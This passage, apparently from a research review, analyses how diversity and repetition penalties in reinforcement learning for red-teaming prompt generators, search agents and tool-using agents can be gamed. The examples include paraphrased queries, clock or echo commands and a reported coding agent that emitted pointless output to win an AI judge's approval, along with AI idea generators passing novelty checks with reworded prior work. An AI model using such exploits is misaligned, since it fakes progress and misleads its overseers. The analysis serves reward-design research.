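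The model trained on single attempts has a style diversity of 0.56, higher than the 0.50 of the model rewarded for diversity on whole embeddings. This is odd because, according to the paper, the single-attempt model's successive attempts at a goal were mostly the same. The discrepancy probably arises because the diversity figures compare prompts written at the same step for different goals, while the reward compares successive attempts at one goal. The table is therefore only an indirect test of whether the reward made successive attempts differ.

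In the second task, Beutel and colleagues also tested an earlier method, a curiosity reward that penalizes similarity to recent prompts. The resulting prompts had an overall diversity of 0.08, compared with 0.02 from training on success alone, but the researchers still found them "fairly uniform to the human eye".

They had more success with a reward for similarity, which kept the model's first attempt close to an example prompt. The examples differed from goal to goal, so the attempts stayed different too. In a comparison with one run per version, this reward raised diversity significantly.

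### Rewards that weaken as the history grows

Beutel and colleagues compared each attempt only with others in the same rollout, so their model could go through the same sequence of styles for every goal. The curiosity method in its original form compares each prompt with everything the model has written during training and deducts the average similarity from the reward. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiveR-CT* that this reward weakens as the history grows, because one more prompt hardly changes the average. A model can then keep earning reward by repeating an unusual prompt.

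Suppose a typical new prompt has an average similarity of 0.3 to the history, and the model finds an outlier with an average of 0.1. Each time the model repeats the outlier, it adds an identical copy to the history. Raising the outlier's average to 0.3 takes about 29 repeats if the history holds 100 prompts, and about 28,600 if it holds 100,000.

DiveR-CT addresses this by averaging similarity over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts. Once the history holds 16 copies of a prompt, repeating it again gives an average similarity of 1, however long the history is. The method also treats success as a threshold to pass instead of a score to maximise.

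When Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings, the curiosity method's prompts had drifted mostly in one direction, while DiveR-CT's covered the space more evenly. Their ablation, which compared using 16 neighbours with averaging over the whole history, gives weaker support for using 16. Both versions had a success rate of about 69%. The whole-history version had the higher mean distance between prompts (0.411 ± 0.012 against 0.391 ± 0.022), as expected, since its reward is close to that measure. The 16-neighbour version had a higher Vendi score for word sequences (0.964 ± 0.014 against 0.896 ± 0.055, after rescaling). The Vendi scores for embeddings were nearly equal, at 0.123 and 0.117.

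All of these metrics are based on word sequences or embeddings, as are the rewards, so rewording old prompts could have raised them too.

### Falling diversity without a diversity reward

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded a prompt-writing model only for success while training the model under test to resist its prompts. Tava measured diversity as the mean cosine distance between eight prompts written for the same test case, averaged over 26 cases. After 24 updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained model's diversity. In two runs, diversity rose before falling, reaching 166% of its starting level in one of them.

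Part of the loss of diversity is associated with longer prompts. The average prompt grew by between 16% and 107%, and longer prompts were already closer together in the embedding space before training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss was only 28% to 32%. Beutel and colleagues, however, found that extra text raised diversity. The effect of length probably depends on whether the added text differs from prompt to prompt.

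The embedding figure also misses differences between the runs. The first and third runs lost nearly the same amount of embedding diversity, but they differed in the mix of prompts that succeeded. Tava sorted successful prompts into seven broad types, and at the last update the most common type made up 79% of successes in the first run and only 32% in the third. The share of near-duplicates, with a similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%, but Tava notes that paraphrases built on the same template can fall below that cut-off.

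These runs had no diversity reward, so faking variety would not have raised the model's reward. They show the narrowing that designers want to prevent, at least for this training set-up. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may have made the figures look more reliable than they are.

### Four penalties on repeated searches

Judging whether two test prompts are really different usually takes a person or another model. Search queries are easier to check because researchers can compare the pages each query returns. Four training methods for search agents discourage repetition in different ways, and only one of them uses this comparison.

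*SAGE*, the query-rewriting method, penalises only an exact copy of the user's query and does not compare a rewrite with earlier ones.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, count how many distinct queries an agent makes. A query counts if it is 20 to 120 characters long and its overlap with the queries already counted is at most 0.3. The overlap is

2 × number of matching characters / total characters in both queries,

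where the matching stretches must come in the same order in both. If the agent's final answer is wrong, each counted query adds 0.01 to the reward, up to a limit of five queries. If the answer is right, each one subtracts 0.01. The whole term fades to zero about halfway through training.

*O²-Searcher* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all the queries in a rollout, adjusted to discourage too few or too many queries. This reward applies only to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. It depends on the text of the queries, not on the pages they return.

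*StepSearch* penalizes the agent by the share of returned pages it has already seen. If the agent has seen two of three pages before, the penalty is 0.67. *StepSearch* also gives a reward for information gain, based on how much closer the returned pages come to a set of reference documents known to contain the answer.

### One paraphrase under all four

In an example from Mei and colleagues, a user asked when Ford stopped producing the 7.3 diesel, a truck engine. One agent searched for "when did Ford stop producing the 7.3 diesel" and another for "when did Ford quit making the 7.3 diesel". Each search returned three pages, and two of them appeared in both sets of results.

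Suppose one agent makes both searches in that order. The first query copies the user's question, and the table compares the second query with an exact repeat of the first.

| Penalty | What it compares | Exact repeat | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | Query and user's question | Fixed deduction | No deduction |
| Li and colleagues | Characters in the queries | Overlap 1, does not count as new | Overlap 0.82, does not count as new |
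| Mei and colleagues | Embeddings of the queries | Distance 0 | Small positive distance |
| *StepSearch* | Pages returned | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.67 |

SAGE's penalty doesn't apply to the paraphrase. If the comparison is strict, it wouldn't apply to the copy either, because the agent left off the user's question mark. The paraphrase earns a small reward under the embedding method, with the amount depending on the embedding model, and none under the character test.

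The paraphrase also avoids a third of StepSearch's penalty, but only because one of the three pages it returned was new. The first search returned a page about the Ford Taurus, a car, and the second returned one about the engine itself instead. A paraphrase that returned the same three pages would receive the full penalty.

The character test catches this paraphrase but can miss others. The query "7.3 diesel Ford production end date" is for the same fact, but moving the engine's name to the front breaks the order of the matching stretches. Its overlap with the first query is 0.26, so it counts as new. The test can also reject new questions, such as "which engine replaced the 7.3 diesel", which has an overlap of 0.53. Li and colleagues report that their trained agent's queries still had an average similarity of about 0.5 on this measure, so many queries that are really new must fail the test.

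The published procedure has another weakness. It compares a new query with the already counted queries one at a time and accepts it as soon as it differs enough from one of them. A slight variant of the first query could therefore count as new if the second query was about something else. The actual code may be stricter.

When the final answer is right, each counted query reduces the reward by 0.01, so the agent is penalized for asking a new question but not for a paraphrase that fails the test. Li and colleagues wanted to discourage unnecessary searches, but this penalty misses paraphrases, which are often the least necessary ones.

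### Searching for something unrelated

An agent can also lower its measured repetition by changing the subject. For open-ended questions, Mei and colleagues give query diversity a weight of 0.4 and factual accuracy a weight of 0.2. Before the adjustment for the number of queries, the agent earns 0.04 for two queries with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.36 for two with a similarity of 0.1. A perfect factual score adds 0.2, so the agent could gain more from one irrelevant search than from getting every fact right.

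StepSearch's penalty has a milder version of this problem. An irrelevant search that returns three new pages has no information gain and no penalty, so it scores 0. A useful search with a gain of 0.2 scores lower if one of its three pages was already retrieved, at 0.2 − 0.33 = −0.13. The reward for the final answer counteracts this, because useful searches make a right answer more likely.

### What the ablations found

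*SAGE* reports that, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need information from more than one page, changing the model's instructions had a larger effect than penalizing it for copying the original query. The paper measures search quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant pages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. With instructions that allowed the model to keep the original query, it changed 50.9% of queries and scored 0.671. Instructions that encouraged exploration raised these figures to 95.1% and 0.694. Adding a penalty of 0.02 for copying raised the share of changed queries to 99.8% but did not improve the quality score, which was 0.692.

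Li and colleagues added their components one at a time. Adding query counting raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 36.3% to 39.4%. But that component also includes the length limits and the reward for searching more after a wrong answer, so the similarity test may have contributed little to the gain. By the end of training, the agent made only about 1.3 searches per question, so most rollouts had no second query to compare with the first.

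Mei and colleagues trained their agent with and without the diversity reward. With the reward, the factual score on open-ended questions rose from 0.229 to 0.252, though the test had only 60 questions. Accuracy on questions with a single answer also rose, by about one percentage point, even though the diversity reward does not apply to them. These gains suggest that the agent did not fill its rollouts with irrelevant searches, or at least not enough to harm its answers.

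*StepSearch* separates the effects of the penalty from those of the reward for information gain. The table shows the average F1 score over four benchmarks, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. In every version, the larger model also received a reward for using suitable search terms.

| Rewards for each search | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
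|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 41.9% |
| Redundancy penalty only | 28.3% | 43.3% |
| Information gain only | 38.6% | 41.2% |
| Both | 39.9% | 46.0% |

The paper concludes that the penalty alone does not improve search. This is plausible, because an agent can avoid old pages without finding useful ones. The averages rose by 2.9 and 1.4 points with the penalty alone, but differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. In the larger model, the two rewards worked much better together than either alone, while in the smaller one nearly all of the improvement came from the information gain reward.

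### Possible but unreported

None of the four papers describes an agent that learned to earn more reward by paraphrasing its queries or searching for something irrelevant. The only hack they report is the copying that *SAGE* set out to stop. But paraphrasing would hardly show up in the published figures if it happened. *SAGE* counts a query as changed however small the change, and Li and colleagues measure query variety with the same character overlap that they use in the reward.

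The incentive to make pointless changes also differs a good deal between systems. SAGE's model has little reason to make them beyond avoiding the copy penalty, because its search systems are so sensitive to phrasing that a small edit can sharply lower the quality score. In SE-Search, the reward for distinct queries is at most 0.05 and ends halfway through training. Mei and colleagues' agent has the strongest incentive, because query diversity counts for twice as much as accuracy on open-ended questions throughout training.

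## Penalties on repeated tool calls and observations

A search agent often repeats itself in new words, but agents with tools also repeat identical calls and get identical replies. A program can easily detect these exact repeats, so researchers have counted them and tried several ways to prevent them.

### How often agents loop

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a step in which the agent repeats an earlier call and receives the same observation. Calls count as the same even if their spacing or argument order differs, but the observations must match exactly. The paper's main test is CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. In one task, the open model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, found one at row 3, column 0, and then repeated the search without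 marking that server as visited, so it kept getting the same answer.

Long runs don't fit into a model's context window, so many systems replace the older steps with a summary. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the system summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens. To find out why, researchers copied the agent's history at 300 points in these runs and deleted the record of its latest call from half of the copies. The agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time without the record and 3.3% of the time with it.

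Missing records don't explain every loop. With summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in its context in 25.2% of runs. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the system had already summarised. Some of those repeats may have been sensible, because the agent needs to fetch a result again if the summary has lost it. The definition still counts them as loops because it compares each step with the whole run rather than with what remains in the agent's context.

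Runs with loops fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with a loop and 12% of those without one. Loops can cause failure by using up the step limit, but hard tasks also lead to longer runs with more chances to loop, so these figures don't show how many failures the loops caused.

### Two ways to train against loops

Chen and colleagues compared their method, DeLoop, with a plain penalty that deducted reward for every looping step while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. DeLoop instead pairs a looping action from one of the agent's runs with the first later action in the same run that is different and not a loop. In the server task, the agent eventually marked the server as visited, so DeLoop pairs the repeated search with that action. Training then raises the probability of the later action relative to the looping one, given the same history. This needs no task reward, and 82.6%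 of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

The table gives the results on 300 new tasks. All versions except the first worked with summarised histories.

| Qwen3-8B on CodeGym | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Untrained, summarised history | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Penalty on each loop | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
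| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Both methods removed most of the loops, but neither changed the success rate by more than chance could explain. Loops wasted this model's steps but apparently weren't what kept it from solving more tasks. DeLoop training did help larger models, raising the success rate from 45.1% to 52.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and from 37.7% to 44.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

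The penalty has to apply to individual steps. When the agent received a single reward per run for avoiding loops, it still looped in 47.3% of tasks.

### Whether near-duplicates replaced the loops

An agent could escape the loop detector by changing an argument slightly. Chen and colleagues checked for this by counting near-duplicates. These are calls to the same tool with different arguments that either return an identical observation or differ only by a small edit. Near-duplicates fell from 34.3% of actions before training to 19.0% after DeLoop. Runs also became much shorter, so the number of near-duplicates per task fell from about 5.1 to 0.9. The agent therefore did not replace exact repeats with slightly altered ones.

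The paper doesn't give this figure for the agent trained with the penalty, where such a swap is more likely. That agent generates new runs throughout training, so training reinforces any trick that avoids the deduction. With DeLoop, the model learns from a fixed set of old runs, so it can't try an altered repeat and get a higher reward for it.

Near-duplicate calls are often legitimate, too. For example, an agent that scans row 3 of a grid and then row 4 makes two nearly identical calls. When the untrained agent had its full history, near-duplicates were more common in tasks it solved than in tasks it failed.

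### Avoiding loops by stopping early

An agent can also avoid repeating itself by doing less. Given 250 points where an agent had looped, the untrained model ended the task next at 3.6% of them, DeLoop at 24.0%, and the model trained with the penalty at 26.0%. None of the trained models became more likely to take the action that had broken the loop in the original run.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit that helps explain this. Suppose that after the system has summarised the history, every action the agent takes has at least a probability δ of being a loop, given what the agent can see. If the agent averages at most ε loops per task, it can average at most ε/δ actions per task. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.4 actions. An agent that can't tell new actions from old ones can therefore reach a low loop rate only by taking very few actions.

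They also tested whether stopping early made the answers worse. DeLoop answered within four steps on average in 164 of the 300 tasks. On those tasks, DeLoop and the untrained agent both solved 30.1% of their runs, but DeLoop averaged 2.7 steps and the untrained agent averaged 13.0. The uncertainty is about six percentage points either way, so stopping early could still have caused a moderate loss. Training with a higher learning rate did make the agent stop too early. That agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks, yet it would rank best in the study by loop rate alone, because it looped in only 0.7% of tasks.

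### A penalty on repeated observations

The other approach is to ignore the call and compare only what comes back. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, keep a list of every observation in the current episode and add this to the task reward at each step:

- −γ if the new observation is already on the list
- 0 if it is not.

The penalty γ was 1/40 of the reward for success. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and one of 1/100 had no clear effect.

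The main test, ALFWorld, is a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Every impossible action returns the message "Nothing happens." The first such message in an episode carries no penalty, and each later one carries a penalty of γ, whichever action caused it. The penalty therefore discourages impossible actions in general as well as repeats of one particular action.

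Dupty and colleagues relate the penalty to entropy, which measures how evenly an episode is spread over different observations. If an episode has L observations and D of them are duplicates, its entropy H satisfies

log L − ((D + 1)/L) × log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D).

In an episode of 51 observations, the entropy lies between 1.84 and 3.04 if 30 are duplicates, and between 3.41 and 3.71 if 10 are. At a fixed episode length, fewer duplicates therefore raise both the minimum and maximum possible entropy. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that avoids duplicates by ending the episode early.

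The penalty can also apply to a step that raises the entropy. If an agent has seen one room nine times and another once, a second visit to the rarer room raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.47 but still incurs the penalty γ.

The best evidence for the penalty comes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice, changing only γ. After 100 training steps, the researchers tested both agents on the same 128 episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones.

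| | Familiar scenes, no penalty | Familiar scenes, penalty | New scenes, no penalty | New scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Found the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Completed the task | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

The agent couldn't have faked the last two measures by producing new text. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference may be luck, but the gains are large and appear in both kinds of scene.

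With full training, the agent completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.6% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded in 78.3% of tasks, compared with 67.1%. Fewer repeats can hardly explain much of the WebShop gain, because 40.8% of the agent's steps there were repetitive, barely lower than the 43.3% for GiGPO, another training method tested for comparison.

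### Tools that echo or print the time

Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent controls its actions but not the text of its observations, so it can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state. This is a good reason to compare observations. The argument holds in ALFWorld, where the game draws its replies from fixed templates, but it fails for many ordinary tools.

Suppose a search tool prints the query above its results. An agent searches for "7.3 diesel end date" and then for "7.3 diesel end date please". The tool returns the same pages both times, but the first line, which the agent wrote, is different, so the observations don't match and the agent isn't penalized.

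An agent with access to a command line can get new observations from the same call by running the command that prints the time, because the output changes whenever the time does. This is the text equivalent of the noisy television with a remote control. The agent can also attach this command to any other, so that listing the same folder twice gives two different observations.

The table shows which repeats each rule would catch.

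| What the agent does | Same call | Same observation | DeLoop's test (both the same) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a search and gets the same pages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Adds a stray word and gets the same pages | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Adds a stray word, and the tool prints the query with the pages | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Repeats a command whose output includes the time | Caught | Missed | Missed |

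Suppose the reward for success is 1, the penalty γ for each repeat is 0.025, and an agent is stuck with 40 steps left. If it repeats a failed action for all 40 steps, it loses 40 × 0.025 = 1, as much as it would gain from success. Reading the clock 40 times or exploring new places incurs no penalty, but walking back through a familiar room loses 0.025. If going back raises the chance of success by less than 2.5 percentage points, the agent does better by reading the clock. An episode of 51 clock readings would also have the highest possible entropy, log 51, or about 3.93.

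Because the clock only avoids a deduction, an agent that can make progress on the task has little reason to bother with it.

Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or free-form observations need another measure, such as embedding similarity. Embedding similarity would catch a page that differs only in its timestamp, but it could also penalise small changes that matter, such as a test report going from one failure to none. Chen and colleagues tried something similar when selecting training pairs, treating observations as the same if they were at least 90% similar. In a single run, loops fell to 3.0% of tasks, but success also fell to 20.0%.

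A safer fix is to remove the echoed query and the timestamp before comparing, or to compare only the results, as StepSearch does with the pages returned. The designer then has to know each tool's output format. Neither method stops an agent from making real but useless changes, such as creating empty files with new names and listing the folder after each one.

### Commands that satisfied a judge

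None of these studies reports an agent using a clock or an echo to avoid a repetition penalty. But *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent learned to produce pointless output to earn a different reward. The method divides each run into stages, such as reproducing a bug and checking the fix, and rewards the agent when a stage meets its goal. Programs check some goals, and a language model judges the others.

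The paper warns that an agent could rerun the same test several times to convince the judge that it had repeatedly attempted a fix. The researchers observed similar behavior, in which the agent learned to print text with the echo command and to repeat commands that only read files or did nothing.

They added rules that can only lower the reward for a step. The rules penalise:

- the third run in a row of the same command
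- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands or scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last that contain no action
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has been modified.

An agent gets no bonus for satisfying the rules. After 30 training steps, an agent trained with the rules solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 49.4% for one trained without them. Training without the rules increased repeated commands by 66.8% relative to the untrained model, while training with them almost eliminated such commands. That last result is partly circular, because the researchers counted repeats with the same rules they trained on, but the higher success rate suggests that the agent was not merely hiding its repeats.

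The formula leaves a gap that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. When every attempt at a problem fails, a step scores −0.8 if the judge approves its stage and −1.2 if not. A step that breaks a rule scores −1 in an approved stage. So a pointless command that gets its stage approved still scores better than an honest step in a rejected stage, and so do the other steps in its stage. The rules penalize pointless steps much more when most attempts succeed, because such a step can then lower the score from 1.5 to −1. This may be why the agent gave up such commands anyway.

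### Charging for every call

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for all kinds of waste, including exact repeats. They used a language model to judge 221 runs by two Qwen models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The judge found at least one call that could have been left out or merged with another in 82.8% of the runs, and labeled 68.0% of all calls removable. These figures rely on hindsight, because a search that finds nothing looks removable afterwards, but the agent could not have known that beforehand.

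Repeated calls were more often associated with wrong answers than other unnecessary calls were. Among runs with removable calls, 68.1% of those with a repeated call ended in a wrong answer, compared with 42.2% of those with a call that added no information.

CARE-PO's reward charges for every call and charges twice for an exact repeat. Before training, a language model estimates how many calls each task needs. The cost of a run is

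u = (calls + exact repeats) / estimated calls needed + share of the required evidence not found,

and the reward for a correct answer is 1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − u) at the standard setting. Suppose a task needs four calls and the agent finds all the evidence. Four calls earn 1.00, an additional reworded repeat lowers this to 0.88, and an additional exact repeat lowers it to 0.77. Rewording saves about half of the charge, but leaving the call out saves all of it. Under a similarity penalty, by contrast, a sufficiently reworded call can be free.

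Penalizing repeated tool calls risks making the agent stop using its tools. This happened to a 27-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which measures efficiency against the shortest correct run in the group. The model's calls fell to 0.01 per run. CARE-PO penalizes missing evidence and adds a successful example run to each group, and agents trained with it kept calling tools.

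On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter model made 3.4 calls per question when prompted for low effort, down from 8.3, and its success rate barely changed (40.2% to 39.8%). The judge classed 58% of the calls saved as repeats, but 21% as necessary. The same model lost accuracy on four sets of simpler questions, including 2Wiki, where success fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

### When repeating is right

After fixing a bug, an agent should rerun the failed test. A rule against repeated calls penalises this, while a rule against repeated observations allows it if the result changes. But an unchanged result can also be useful. If all tests passed before an edit and pass again afterwards, the second run shows that the edit didn't break anything they check. DeLoop's criterion would count this rerun as a loop because the call and the observation are both identical. The last rule from Wang and colleagues correctly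 allows it because the agent modified something in between. An agent might exploit that exception by making a trivial edit before each rerun.

Polling, or checking repeatedly whether a job has finished, is harder to accommodate because the agent changes nothing between checks. Ten identical replies that a build is still running would incur a total penalty of 9 × 0.025 = 0.225 under the scheme of Dupty and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' rules penalise both waiting and checking again. If each reply includes the elapsed time, the replies differ and the observation penalty disappears. Timestamps therefore make the penalty fairer to an agent that is waiting, although they also let an agent cheat. Designers could avoid the problem by providing a tool that replies only once, when the job is done.

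An agent should also repeat its description when the scene hasn't changed, and a reward for accuracy allows this. The agents in *VAGEN* look at images from games and simulators, describe the current state and predict the next one. During training, a judging model compares these descriptions with the simulator's record of the true state, so a repeated description can earn reward if it is accurate. There is no such record for an agent on the open web, where a repeated sentence can also be true but useless.

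Training against loops also discourages some useful repeats. Chen and colleagues looked at 80 points where an earlier call had returned different results at different times, so trying it again was reasonable. The untrained agent repeated the call 51.7% of the time and the DeLoop agent 36.1%. Loops fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of all steps, much more sharply than repeats that returned something new, which fell from 10.6% to 5.8%.

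### Blocking repeats instead

A system can also refuse to run a repeated call. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returns the earlier result with a warning. The blocker needed no training, and it reduced loops among the calls that ran to 5.7% of tasks, about the same as with DeLoop. But the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it used about as many steps as before, so blocking saved little beyond the repeated tool runs.

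A blocker also has to act before the call runs, while a penalty can be based on what the call returns. About 30% of the untrained agent's repeated calls returned something new, and a blocker would have replaced those results with old ones. The blocker did no visible harm in this test, where the agent solved 25.3% of tasks with it and 25.1% without it, but old results could do more harm when an agent has to retest code or wait for a job.

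A blocker for repeated calls that is added after training doesn't reward the agent for disguising repeats. The agent may still reword a call after a warning, but it doesn't learn to do this better. Penalising repeated words as the model writes is a poor substitute. With one common setting of this penalty, the agent looped in 65.7% of tasks, more than with no penalty.

The two approaches also work together. With both DeLoop training and the blocker, the agent ran a looping call in only 1.3% of tasks and solved 27.7%. This was a single run, though, and the gain in success could be due to chance.

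## Audits of AI systems that search for new research ideas and programs

Most systems that search for new research ideas or better computer programs generate many candidates and discard those that fail a novelty test. Like the blocker for repeated tool calls, they filter outputs without training the generator on the results. Audits of these systems therefore show what passes a novelty test used as a filter, but not what a model would learn if it were rewarded for passing.

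Suppose 70% of a system's ideas are new, 20% are obvious copies of published work and 10% are reworded copies. If a test removes only the obvious copies, one in eight of the remaining ideas will be a reworded copy, however long the system runs. If the system also trained on the ideas that passed, that share could keep growing, because it may be easier to reword an old idea than to have a new one.

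### Duplicates among generated ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, for 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. They then compared the ideas' embeddings and discarded any idea whose cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8, a threshold they chose after looking at examples. About 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, remained. Later batches contained fewer and fewer unique ideas, so the total levelled off.

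The 5% figure depends heavily on how many ideas the model generates. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used the same program to generate 500 ideas per topic and kept 138, or 28%. The run behind the 5% figure generated eight times as many ideas but yielded only about 45% more unique ones.

Some of this levelling off may come from the rule, because a new idea counts only if its similarity to every earlier idea is below the threshold. If two different ideas on a topic had a 1% chance of exceeding 0.8, a new idea would have an 87% chance of exceeding it with at least one of 200 earlier ideas (treating the comparisons as independent). The rule can also miss a repeated idea that is worded differently, so the true number of distinct ideas could be higher or lower than 200.

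79 researchers reviewed the best AI ideas left after further ranking and filtering, alongside ideas by human experts, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI ideas almost one point higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. But reviewers often disagreed about the ideas' overall quality. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

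### Experts who looked for the original

The reviewers had judged how novel each idea seemed, but they had not set out to find a source for it. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for sources for the ideas in 50 documents, and told them to assume that the documents were plagiarised. The documents were 36 new proposals from the program by Si and colleagues, four proposals that the same team had published as examples, and ten example papers from the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers.

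The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. For every score of 4 or 5, the researchers emailed the earlier authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The researchers couldn't reach the authors in another six cases, and counting these raises the share to 36%. The authors confirmed five of the 14 published examples and seven of the 36 new proposals, so the published examples did no better.

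One example was a proposal to use a "resonance graph" to estimate how certain a language model is about its answers. The earlier reviewers had not noticed that a published method used the same construction, under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and that the remaining steps matched too.

People who are told to look for plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the authors lowered the expert's score by two points or more. The final figures include those corrections. More importantly, the experts didn't examine any proposals by people, so the study can't show whether the AI systems copied more than human researchers do. The experts may also have missed some sources because they had limited time.

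### Why the automated checks missed them

The program by Si and colleagues ends with its own plagiarism check. A language model searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and compares the proposal with the ten most similar papers it finds. According to Gupta and Pruthi, this step removes only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that scored 5 had passed such a check.

To find out where such checks fail, they had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as new proposals, worded to avoid detection. They then tested several ways of catching the copies.

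| Method | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the original paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the original paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching for the original | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, searching for the original | 68.5% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector | 0% |

The last two rows come from a smaller test with 36 copies. The models usually identified a copy when they were given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. New terminology makes this harder, because a search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to return a paper about adjacency matrices.

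A novelty check can also pass known ideas that nobody has disguised. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, used the AI Scientist to look for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems. Its check labelled all ten of its ideas novel, along with two the researchers had supplied. Several were established techniques, such as micro-batching (updating a model after each small group of examples) and adaptive learning rates. Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on keyword searches. This was a small test on one topic, and the check had rejected some ideas in earlier trials.

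*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) gives two examples of other mistakes. The AI Scientist's novelty check judged the code that came with an idea instead of the idea itself. The check from Si and colleagues compares an idea with one paper at a time, so it passed ideas that shared their purpose with several papers when no single paper was close enough.

### Rejecting copies without rejecting new ideas

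A check that rejects everything would catch every copy, so an audit also has to measure how many new ideas a check rejects. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven existing checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They had a language model disguise each of 95 recent papers in four ways, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring with a different theoretical starting point. Each check received a disguised paper and a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. The researchers then removed the original, which made the same proposal new relative to the pool.

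They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that had no match in the earlier literature but shared at least one contribution with papers published later. A good check should accept these ideas. The table shows the share of proposals rejected by four of the existing checks and by the researchers' own check, ClaimNov.

| Check | Disguised papers, original in the pool | Disguised papers, original removed | Ideas that researchers later pursued |
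|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| CoI-Agent, another idea generator | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw (keyword overlap) | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

In Liu and colleagues' test, the check from Si and colleagues rejected almost everything, whereas it had removed about 1% of proposals in its original setting. The AI Scientist's check, which had accepted all 12 ideas in the recommender study, caught every disguised paper. The results probably differed because Liu and colleagues used a newer judging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and supplied the relevant papers instead of leaving the check to find them. A novelty check's error rate therefore depends on the model and the search system as much as on the rule.

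The researchers scored each check by subtracting the share of new ideas it rejected from the share of copies it caught, so a perfect check scores 1. A cut-off on the highest cosine similarity scored only 0.21 with a general-purpose embedding model, compared with 0.57 for a standard measure of shared words and 0.95 for ClaimNov.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims, such as a new method or a new result. It finds similar claims in earlier papers and rates how fully each covers the new claim. A stronger model then uses all the ratings to decide whether to reject the proposal.

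ClaimNov was much less successful with ideas that repeated earlier work without a deliberate disguise. Human annotators examined 45 of the ideas that were later pursued and judged that 17 had already been done, but ClaimNov rejected none of the 17. Another test used 407 generated ideas that a language model had matched to an existing paper. ClaimNov rejected 18% of them, while the same judge reading the nearest abstracts rejected 55%. Those matches are noisy, but the results suggest that ClaimNov accepts so many new ideas partly because it is generally lenient.

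Liu and colleagues propose using a check like ClaimNov as a reward for training AI scientists. Their tests don't show how well it would work as a reward, because nobody trained the model that wrote the disguises to get past it. Even without training, retries could weaken the check. It missed 8% of the most elaborate disguises, so a system that could try four independent disguises of the same paper would get at least one through 28% of the time. In a small pilot, the generator could revise a rejected idea up to three times, but ClaimNov rejected only three of the 40 first attempts.

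### Training idea generators

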